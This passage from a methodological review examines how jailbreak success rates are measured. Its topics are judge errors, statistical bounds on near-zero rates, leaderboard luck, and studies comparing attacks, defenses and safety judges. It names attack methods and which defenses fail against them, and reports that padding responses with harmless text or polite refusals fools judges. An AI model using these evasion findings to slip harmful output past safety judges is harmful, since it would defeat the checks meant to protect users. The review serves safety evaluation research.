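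A judge's overall accuracy does limit the distortion, because the expected score can't differ from α by more than the judge's total error rate. A judge that is 80% accurate can produce an expected score anywhere from 30% to 70% when the true rate is 50%. If a judge is 93% accurate on the responses to both defenses, its errors alone could create a gap of at most 14 points between them. Such errors can't explain SmoothLLM's drop from 80% to 4% against GCG, but they could explain a gap of three or four points between neighbors on a leaderboard.

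If testers know the judge's error rates, they can run the formula backward:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from a language-model judge, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. Those rates have to be estimated from a sample of responses that people have labeled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, meaning that the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures.

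The more tries an attack gets, the more the judge's false positives inflate the success rate, because one false positive is enough to count the request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues work out a hypothetical case with a 1% false positive rate, 50 tries per request and independent mistakes. The measured success rate would be about 39.5% even if no attack had worked. Testing the judge on single responses would not reveal this.

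### Scores near zero

When almost every attack fails, almost every response is an opportunity for a false positive. Take two made-up defenses, and suppose the judge catches 90% of real successes against both:

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (α) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Contribution of real successes | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| Contribution of false positives | 1.99% | 0.1% |
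| Expected ASR | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Defense A is four times as safe but ranks lower. About four-fifths of its score comes from the judge's mistakes. Correcting for them would require knowing the judge's false positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes a lot of labeled data. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 of 100 attacks that people had labeled as failures, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%.

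The judge's accuracy is barely informative when few attacks succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that labels every response as safe is 99% accurate, yet the measured success rate is 0%.

Less extreme judges can also produce a score of zero that reveals little about the true success rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, a different task from judging jailbreaks, and concluded that a near-zero rate from a check that misses most problems is "uninformative about true prevalence". Suppose a jailbreak judge catches only one successful attack in five and never raises a false alarm. A score of 0 out of 100 would then be compatible with a true rate of almost 15%.

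Even with a perfect judge, a measured success rate of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. For n = 100, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 0 successes in 100 requests can't rule out a true rate near 3%. More generally, the chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

The usual error bar for a percentage misses this entirely. Its width is proportional to √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate, so at r = 0 the bar has no width and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize its use for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson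 interval, an older formula that keeps a sensible width at 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is a little more cautious than the 3/n rule because it allows for error on both sides:

| Requests, all blocked | Upper limit by the 5% rule above | Upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computer networks, shows how to report a zero. One of its defenses allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. The paper reports an upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions and describes the result as an estimate for the attacks in the sample. That qualification matters at least as much as the limit, because the calculation treats the tested prompts as a random draw from the attacks that the defense will face. A static attack from 2023 is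 not a random draw from what an attacker will try after studying the defense, so blocking it any number of times sets no limit on how often a new attack will succeed.

The calculation also assumes that 100 requests amount to 100 separate tests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of requests in the set. More than 45% were near-identical to at least one other, at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies. HarmBench had much less duplication, but at a looser threshold of 0.85, 16% of its requests had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in a sample of school math problems of the same size.

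Two requests with similar wording can still get different answers, so these percentages don't convert directly into a number of redundant tests. But suppose the 100 requests came in 50 pairs so alike that a defense always blocked both or neither. A success rate of zero would then be only as informative as zero successes in 50 requests, and the limit would rise from 3.0% to 5.8%.

### The best of many

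Everything so far concerns a single defense chosen in advance. The leader of a leaderboard is chosen by its score, so a defense can rank first with a reported 0% through luck. If 20 defenses each have a true rate of 3% and face 100 requests, each has a 4.8% chance of a perfect score, and the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^20, or about 62%. That defense would take first place although it was no better than the other 19, and it would have only a 4.8% chance of scoring zero again on 100 new requests.

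The 62% figure assumes that the defenses' results are independent, which is probably too strong an assumption when they all face the same requests. If they tended to fail on the same requests, lucky zeros would cluster, and the chance of seeing at least one would be lower. If all 20 defenses always behaved alike, that chance would be 4.8%, the same as for a single defense.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on 14 language model benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score in a sample exceeded the same model's score on the full set. This method accounts for any tendency of models to fail on the same tasks. After scaling the result to the size of the full benchmark, they estimated that the top scores were too high by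 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

None of the 14 benchmarks tests jailbreak defenses, so the figures don't apply directly to defenses. The inflation also tends to shrink near a benchmark's limit, where scores vary less. On one customer-service test, the correction lowered the leader's 98.25% by only 0.18 points. But the top defenses are only a few points apart, so even a small inflation can matter. Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, which for JailbreakBench would mean 400 requests instead of 100. Their correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for selective reporting or tuning to the benchmark, both of which would favor the leader further.

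### What the formulas cannot supply

How much any of this distorts real rankings depends on numbers that most papers don't report. The judge formula requires true and false positive rates for each defense, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely assess judges even for each target model. The formulas for repeated tries require the attempt budget and the spread of difficulty across requests, but the papers they reviewed often defined the success rate ambiguously and left out the code for calculating it. Without detailed logs, researchers usually can't correct a published rate. To find out how large the errors are, they need new experiments that vary the judge on the same responses, or vary the number of tries with the same judge.

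## Experiments that change the judge or the number of attempts

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment that scored the same attacks in several ways. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, leaving out near-duplicates, and used eight types of attack on three small open models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They judged the results by three procedures:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
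- A classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
- A larger language model, Qwen3 30B, follows the written instructions from StrongREJECT. It checks whether the response refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is.

### The same attacks under three judges

These are the average success rates over the three models, worked out from the published results for each model:

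| Attack | Responses considered per request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model rewords the request) | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (search for a string to append) | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
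| AutoDAN (genetic search over prompts) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion techniques | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Average | | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The choice of judge affects how the attacks rank as well as their success rates. Translation ranks first under keyword matching and last under the language model, while persuasion moves from seventh to first. Neither the classifier nor the language model is consistently stricter than the other. The classifier gives translation a far higher success rate than the language model does, but it gives DeepInception 0%, compared with the language model's 37.3%.

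Much of the gap for translation comes from responses that only translate the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses did this. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, but the response gives the attacker nothing useful.

Part of the gap may also come from how each procedure handles several responses to one request. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if any response lacks a refusal phrase. The language model's score is the highest it gives to any response, while the classifier evaluates only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model. The three attacks with the highest keyword rates all had several responses per request. The records don't fully specify which responses each judge received, so the table can't separate the judge's effect from that of the rest of the procedure.

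An experiment like this can show that a ranking depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. Two judges may define success differently, or they may share a definition and make different mistakes. Someone would have to label the individual responses independently to find out whether 0% or 37.3% is closer to the truth for DeepInception. Qwen3 30B may be a biased judge because it also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. Persuasion ranks first under this judge, although PAIR ranks only sixth.

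Nguyen and colleagues are careful about what they claim. They ran the full experiment once and didn't test any differences for statistical significance. They also adapted the attacks to their own computers, so they didn't try to match the scores in the original papers. The choice of requests can't plausibly explain a fall from 96.0% to 2.7%, though it could easily explain the language model's four-point gap (six cases out of 150) between GCG and rewriting.

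### More tries at each request

On Vicuna, with the language model as the judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of the requests and DeepInception on 32%. But rewriting had run five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had produced a single response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

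Both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of 50 requests. The cause of the rewriting gap is less certain, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its tries, and each round builds on the one before. Rewriting also calls the model to revise prompts and check for refusals, so equal numbers of responses don't mean equal effort. DeepInception's gain is easier to interpret because it only received more tries. If those tries had been independent and every request equally hard, five tries would have succeeded on about 85% of the requests. The actual rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

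Repeating a request can work without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 original requests 100 times, using their software's default setting for randomness in word choice. With one try per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 tries, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. One author read the responses and put the rate at about 42%, a figure the paper calls informal.

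Even 42% is a large increase from zero. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out.

Chouldechova and colleagues had earlier used repetition to question whether elaborate jailbreaks beat simple persistence. They took the 160 requests from Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, which compared 17 attacks on eight models. The best attack in that comparison, a handwritten template combined with a random search, reached 88% on Llama 2 7B. Most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of them. (The main text names the 7B model, while the appendix says that the runs on these requests used the 13B version.)

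The comparison with 88% is loose, as they acknowledge, because the two teams used different judges. They expected the judges to mostly agree, but later results make that less likely. They used Huang and colleagues' classifier. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 repetitions, the rate was 80% with that classifier but 50% with the language model as judge. The 83% might therefore have been much lower if only useful answers had counted. The requests were also easy, since some were not really harmful.

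The experiment is still a good argument for a simple control. If an attack gets 50 tries, testers should also send the plain request 50 times. Otherwise they can't tell how much of the success rate comes from the attack rather than from repetition.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that changing a model's randomness setting can greatly affect the success rate over many tries while barely affecting the rate for one. On a different set of 100 requests, Llama 2 13B had a single-try success rate of about 20% at nearly every randomness setting, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and 49 tries were often enough for such a request to succeed at least once. A defense could therefore look equally good at two settings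 after one try but very different after 49.

### Why published rates are hard to repeat

A careful author can report the judge and the attempt budget, but success rates also depend on details that authors often leave out or don't notice. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and varied the conversation format, the filter for unusable characters and the model's numerical precision. A competent researcher might have used any of these versions. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

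A single space token made an even bigger difference on Llama 2 7B. The model begins every response with this token, but the software doesn't add it to the text that GCG tries to make the model produce. GCG's success rate was 91% when the team added the token by hand and 63% when they didn't. The program doesn't report an error when the token is missing, so an author who omits it while testing a defense may credit the defense for attacks that failed because of the omission, especially if the rate for the undefended model comes from someone else's paper.

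Small test sets add noise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%, and they list papers that used as few as 40 or 50 requests. Their 14-point spread for GCG comes from 100 requests, so some of it may be chance, though the 28-point gap from the missing token is too large to be explained by chance. They also argue that small tests can be justified, because a strong attack can require hundreds of thousands of computations per request and 50 requests are enough to reveal a large effect.

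Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) write in *AISafetyLab* that rebuilding someone else's method takes a long time if the code isn't public. Even if it is, researchers may need to recreate a particular software environment and adapt the code to new models and requests. Their toolkit puts 13 attacks, 16 defenses and seven scoring methods behind a common interface. But Beyer and colleagues observe that many researchers still write their own code because they find the shared tools inflexible or unreliable, and that academics get little credit for maintaining them.

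Commercial models pose a different problem because the company can replace the model while keeping its name. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. In mid-February 2024, the name "GPT-3.5" started referring to a newer version, and every attack they were tracking except PAIR became less effective. A rate measured correctly in January may therefore be impossible to reproduce in March.

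None of this means that published rates are usually wrong, since *Jailbreak Foundry* matched most of those it tested.

### From ranking attacks to ranking defenses

Most of these experiments rank attacks, while a defense leaderboard ranks the protected models that the attacks target. This difference matters because attacks produce very different kinds of response, such as stories, translations and gibberish, so we would expect a judge to treat them unequally. If a judge inflated the attack success rate of every defense by the same amount, their ranking would not change.

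The results from Nguyen and colleagues give some support to this more hopeful view. Averaged over the eight attacks, their three models come out in the same order under every judge:

| Model | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

But three models are a small sample, and Vicuna is known to be weakly protected. Other comparisons of models do change with the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results that Andriushchenko and colleagues published for one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which makes Sonnet look safer instead of Haiku.

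In the broadest experiment on this point, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a small StrongREJECT model, label the same 5.27 million responses. The StrongREJECT model consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the size of the difference varied by up to 25% between attacks and up to 24% between models. It varied substantially even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. That comparison is probably the closest parallel to a defense leaderboard, because many defenses are also retrained versions of one base model. The experiment doesn't show which judge was more accurate, because nobody labeled the responses by hand.

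Beyer and colleagues also reexamined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge had rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). Most of o1's lead therefore came from the automated judge, although the judge's figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

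There is also some direct evidence that judges treat defenses unequally. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges raise more false alarms on models with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. This would make the defense look worse than it is. Writing style could also make a defense look better than it is. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead, and using a panel of judges reduced the problem without removing it. A defense that makes a model apologize before it complies might benefit from this bias, although the test measured which content judges prefer, not attack success rates.

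### Large tests of defenses

A few teams have compared many defenses under one procedure. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses against 19 attacks on 49 models, using JailbreakBench's 100 requests. Every attack and defense that needed a helper model used the same small one, Llama 3.1 8B, so no method benefited from a better helper.

They judged the results with a rule that looks for refusal phrases and with three language models. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

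κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between the rule and the language models was only 0.071 to 0.126. For example, suppose the rule flags 300 of 1,000 responses as successes, a language model flags 50, and both flag 35 of the same responses. The two judges then agree on 720 responses, or 72%. They would agree on 68% by chance, because both label most responses as failures, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.125.

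The three language models agreed moderately well, but GPT-4o was stricter than the other two even though all three had the same instructions. Shen and colleagues report that the rule gave higher success rates for every defense and that the language models differed more on some defenses than on others. Kappa measures agreement on single responses, so it doesn't show how much these differences change the ranking. Two judges can disagree about many responses and still put the defenses in the same order.

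The defenses typically cut the success rate by a third to a half, but Shen and colleagues found none that was best in every respect. Paraphrasing the prompt and a version of SmoothLLM that preserves meaning gave strong protection. SmoothLLM-type defenses needed up to five times as many tokens, and some defenses lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. The perplexity filter preserved quality but protected less. A leaderboard that shows only attack success rates leaves out these differences in token use and answer quality. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares defenses under equal query budgets for attacks, cites a study by Wang and colleagues that found no universally best option among nine guardrails.

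As in JailbreakBench's first results, the order of the defenses also depends on the attack. Chu and colleagues tested eight defenses with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the success rates for three of their attacks, averaged over eight models:

| Defense | GPTFuzz (altered role-play templates) | PAIR | Translation into Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 61% | 28% |
| Prompt-Guard | 1% | 53% | 27% |
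| Llama Guard 3 | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Perplexity filter | 55% | 60% | 4% |
| Self-Reminder | 49% | 53% | 23% |

A different defense performs best against each attack. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier for jailbreak prompts, stops nearly all attacks that start from well-known templates but does little against PAIR. With all eight defenses on together, the template attacks failed completely, but PAIR still succeeded 17% of the time. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, extended the tests to nine models and again found that defenses easily stop some of the most successful attacks.

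Zhang and colleagues found similar reversals on Vicuna 7B with 50 HarmBench requests. ICD, a defense that adds examples of refusals to the prompt, tied for last among 16 defenses against AutoDAN, with an attack success rate of 90%. But it came second against an attack that hides requests in a cipher, with a rate of 2.3%. Some findings were consistent across teams. Prompt-Guard reduced AutoDAN's success rate to 0% in Zhang's test, and Chu and colleagues also found that it stopped nearly all attacks of that type.

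The evidence that judges can change how defenses rank is fairly strong but mostly indirect, since it comes from comparisons of models and from known biases toward certain styles of response. There is less evidence about the effect of the number of attempts. Chu and colleagues limited most attacks to 50 changes per request and didn't rerun the defenses with other limits, so we can't tell from their results whether a defense that leads at 50 would still lead at 500.

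## Judges checked against human labels

To validate a judge, researchers collect responses from attacked models, ask several people to label each one, and compare the judge's verdicts with the majority label.

A judge can mistakenly count failed attacks as successes (false alarms) or successful attacks as failures (missed harm). A defense will rank too low if the judge raises more false alarms on it than on other defenses, and too high if the judge misses more of the successful attacks against it. Missed harm that affects every defense equally leaves the order unchanged but makes them all look safer than they are.

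Many papers report a judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Precision depends on how often attacks succeed, so a figure from one set of responses may not hold for another. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's classifier on 596 responses from its own validation set, about 45% of them harmful. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If the error rates stayed the same against a strong defense that let through 2% of attacks, the classifier would flag about 19 real successes and 157 failed attacks in every 1,000 responses, a precision of 11%.

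A judge's error rates would probably change, perhaps by a lot, on a different mix of responses, because how hard a response is to judge depends on the attack, the model and the topic. Propaganda, for example, is harder to recognize than a threat of violence. HarmBench's validation set includes responses to many attacks, but it can't cover attacks and models that came later.

Researchers often skip such checks. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, write that researchers rarely test safety judges on anything beyond agreement with people on simple, fixed benchmarks. They gave 13 judges new information or a new definition of safety and found that the verdicts still mostly reflected each judge's original concept of harm, so testers can't assume that rewriting the instructions will change what a judge counts as a successful attack. *Systematic Evaluation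 of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) used two judges and acknowledges that its researchers had not yet compared either with human labels. They also chose their rule for counting partial answers after seeing the main judge's results.

### Responses that a judge had already flagged

Leo Schwinn and colleagues tested judges under attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used GCG, PAIR and three other methods:

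- Direct prompting sends the plain request repeatedly.
- GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in a prompt, with up to 10,000 tries per request.

A small StrongREJECT model scored every response, and people labeled only those it flagged as harmful. Most of the others were refusals, and labeling them would have used up the budget. The labelers used a five-point scale on which partial compliance, level 3, was enough to count as harmful. They rated whether the model had complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

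Some of the paper's figures conflict. One passage gives the total as 6,442 labels, but the two batches add up to 6,642, the number in the abstract. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The correct figures are worse for StrongREJECT, because of the responses it had flagged, people considered only about 22% harmful.

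To compare other judges, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They tested HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge, which on average did only slightly better than guessing. With direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

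Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the score at which the tester counts a response as harmful. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On Llama's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

Using several judges did not reliably help either. The team measured agreement with a score based on entropy:

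agreement = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call a response harmful. The score is 1 if all four judges agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. The judges seem to share some weaknesses, so a majority vote can repeat a mistake instead of correcting it.

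These errors can change which attack looks strongest. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest afterward. It made thousands of attempts per request, so the judge had many chances to produce a false positive.

Multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision is a crude correction, though. If only 20% of flagged responses are harmful, a single flagged response is weak evidence that the attack worked. With five flagged responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8^5), assuming independent errors. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The correction also cannot raise a success rate, so a reported 0% stays at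 0% however many real successes the judge missed.

The judges' average accuracy rose to 70% when only the 41 requests they handled best were kept. The paper gives the average for all 100 requests as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption, so the gain was 13 or 17 percentage points. The team chose the 41 requests using the same labels it then used to measure the gain, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower. A test limited to these requests would also exclude the kinds of harm that judges find hardest to recognize.

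### Why six judges did well elsewhere

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reached a much more favorable result. It tested the judging methods of HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar and StrongREJECT, along with two newer ones, JADES and JailMeter. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a response and then judges them. HarmBench's method used its own classifier, while the other five ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model so that differences between models would not affect the comparison.

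The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four older models under five attacks, including refusals. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of them, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. The second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It leaves out refusals, and people labeled 73 of the responses as successful jailbreaks. These are the results for three of the methods, with the error counts worked out from the published rates:

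| Method | Accuracy | False alarms among 257 failed attacks | Missed among 73 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 30 | 18 |

Accuracy makes the differences between judges look small, partly because a judge that labeled every attack a failure would score 78%. JailbreakBench's method missed a quarter of the successes, and more than a third of the responses it flagged were harmless. JailbreakBench's leaderboard uses a different model as the judge, so these results don't test it directly.

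Mu points out that each dataset came from the developers of one of the tested methods, and that method and its dataset may share assumptions about what counts as a success. JADES came with the JailbreakQR dataset, but it also did best on the dataset that came with JailMeter, so shared assumptions alone are unlikely to explain its lead.

HarmBench's classifier therefore labeled about 88% of the responses correctly in one study and about half correctly in parts of the other. Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses: 900 plain refusals, 50 harmful answers and 50 harmless answers that look harmful. A judge that passes all the refusals and flags everything else is right 95% of the time. If researchers label only the 100 flagged responses, the judge's accuracy on that sample is 50%.

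Schwinn and colleagues, in effect, studied those last 100 responses. Their filter removed nearly all the easy cases and kept the harmless responses that had already misled one judge, and similar judges are likely to make similar mistakes. Removing refusals can't be the whole explanation, because JailMeter-Eva also excludes them and most of its responses were still easy to judge. The filter, the many random variations from Best-of-N and the different definitions of success may have contributed.

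The filtered sample is relevant to leaderboards because an attack success rate counts flagged responses, so the reliability of those flags matters more than the judge's accuracy on obvious refusals. The sample can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it didn't flag. For the other four judges, it can reveal missed harm only among the responses StrongREJECT flagged.

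People don't always agree on the labels either. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled 1,200 responses that had not been filtered by a judge. Their kappa was 0.65 on whether a response was a refusal, which is well above chance but far from full agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, then compared the labels with those of the judge WildGuard. WildGuard called many refusals compliance but made few mistakes in the other direction, so false alarms were common even in this unfiltered sample.

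### Harm that judges miss

For defenses with near-zero success rates, missed harm is the more serious concern because it would make the published rate too low. To measure it, researchers have to label responses that the judges marked as harmless. This takes many labels, since nearly all of those responses really are harmless.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, did label some of them. The attack added random noise to a small model's internal representation of 400 harmful requests, 10,000 times for each, and two judges scored the resulting four million responses. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, flagged far more of them than HarmBench's classifier did. Biroli then labeled a sample of 500 by hand without seeing the verdicts and excluded 37 as unclear:

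| Verdict | Responses | Labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite Guardian, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite Guardian, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench's classifier | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither judge flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Granite Guardian's precision was 14%, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, nearly everything that only Granite Guardian flagged was a false alarm. A strong defense would make every request hard, so most of the attack "successes" still counted against it could be false alarms too.

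The last row points to the opposite error, harmful answers that both judges missed. The rate was 3 out of 96, which across 3.8 million responses would mean about 119,000 missed answers. The labels imply that the two judges together caught only about 29,000 harmful answers. HarmBench's classifier put the success rate at 0.28% of responses, while the human labels suggest about 3.7%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three labels, and Biroli counted partial or degraded harmful content, so a few borderline decisions could account for most of it. But even at the low end of the 95% interval, the judges would have missed about 40,000 harmful answers, more than they caught. A sample of 96 is too small to confirm a near-zero rate.

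Some judges miss most of the harm even in an ordinary validation set. Gao also gave the 596 HarmBench responses to three small language models with brief instructions. The published results imply these success rates for the same responses:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of human labelers | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 3% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 36% |
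| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 3% |

With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, a set of responses that was almost half harmful would look like the output of an excellent defense. Gao didn't tune the judge's instructions and cautions that their wording may have caused some of the misses. Mu's results show that larger models with better instructions can do much better, but all of these models are called "language-model judges".

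A change of style can also hide harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses from JailbreakBench's set for comparing judges, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in three styles. A person who labeled the new versions agreed with at least 99% of the original labels. These are the shares of harmful responses that each judge missed:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
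|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 harmful responses, each one changes the rate by two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The increase for HarmBench's classifier is harder to dismiss, since it missed 6 of the original responses and 18 of the stories. Jailbreaks that use fiction or role-play normally produce stories. A similar weakness might help explain why a different classifier, in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, found no successes for DeepInception, which relies on nested fiction.

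The same team tried to mislead the judges by placing harmless text before and after each response. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, missed every harmful one. HarmBench's classifier missed fewer, but still missed 94% when the added text was long enough. Gao found that a polite refusal placed in front of a harmful answer misled the three small language models in 39% to 88% of the cases they had previously caught. It also misled a human labeler twice in a sample of 80. A defense could cause such errors by accident, for example by adding long warnings to answers that are still harmful, and would then rank higher without being any safer.

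*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides broader but less direct evidence. Its test system, RobustJudge, applies 15 attacks to language models that grade translations, code and answers to knowledge questions. An attack succeeds if it raises the grade of a poor answer. Success depended heavily on the judge model and its instructions, and newer reasoning models were not consistently harder to mislead. Schwinn and colleagues cite RobustJudge as showing that judges can label 100% of harmful responses safe, but that figure matches the WildGuard result from Eiras and colleagues. RobustJudge tested judgments of quality, so its results don't measure how often safety judges miss harm.

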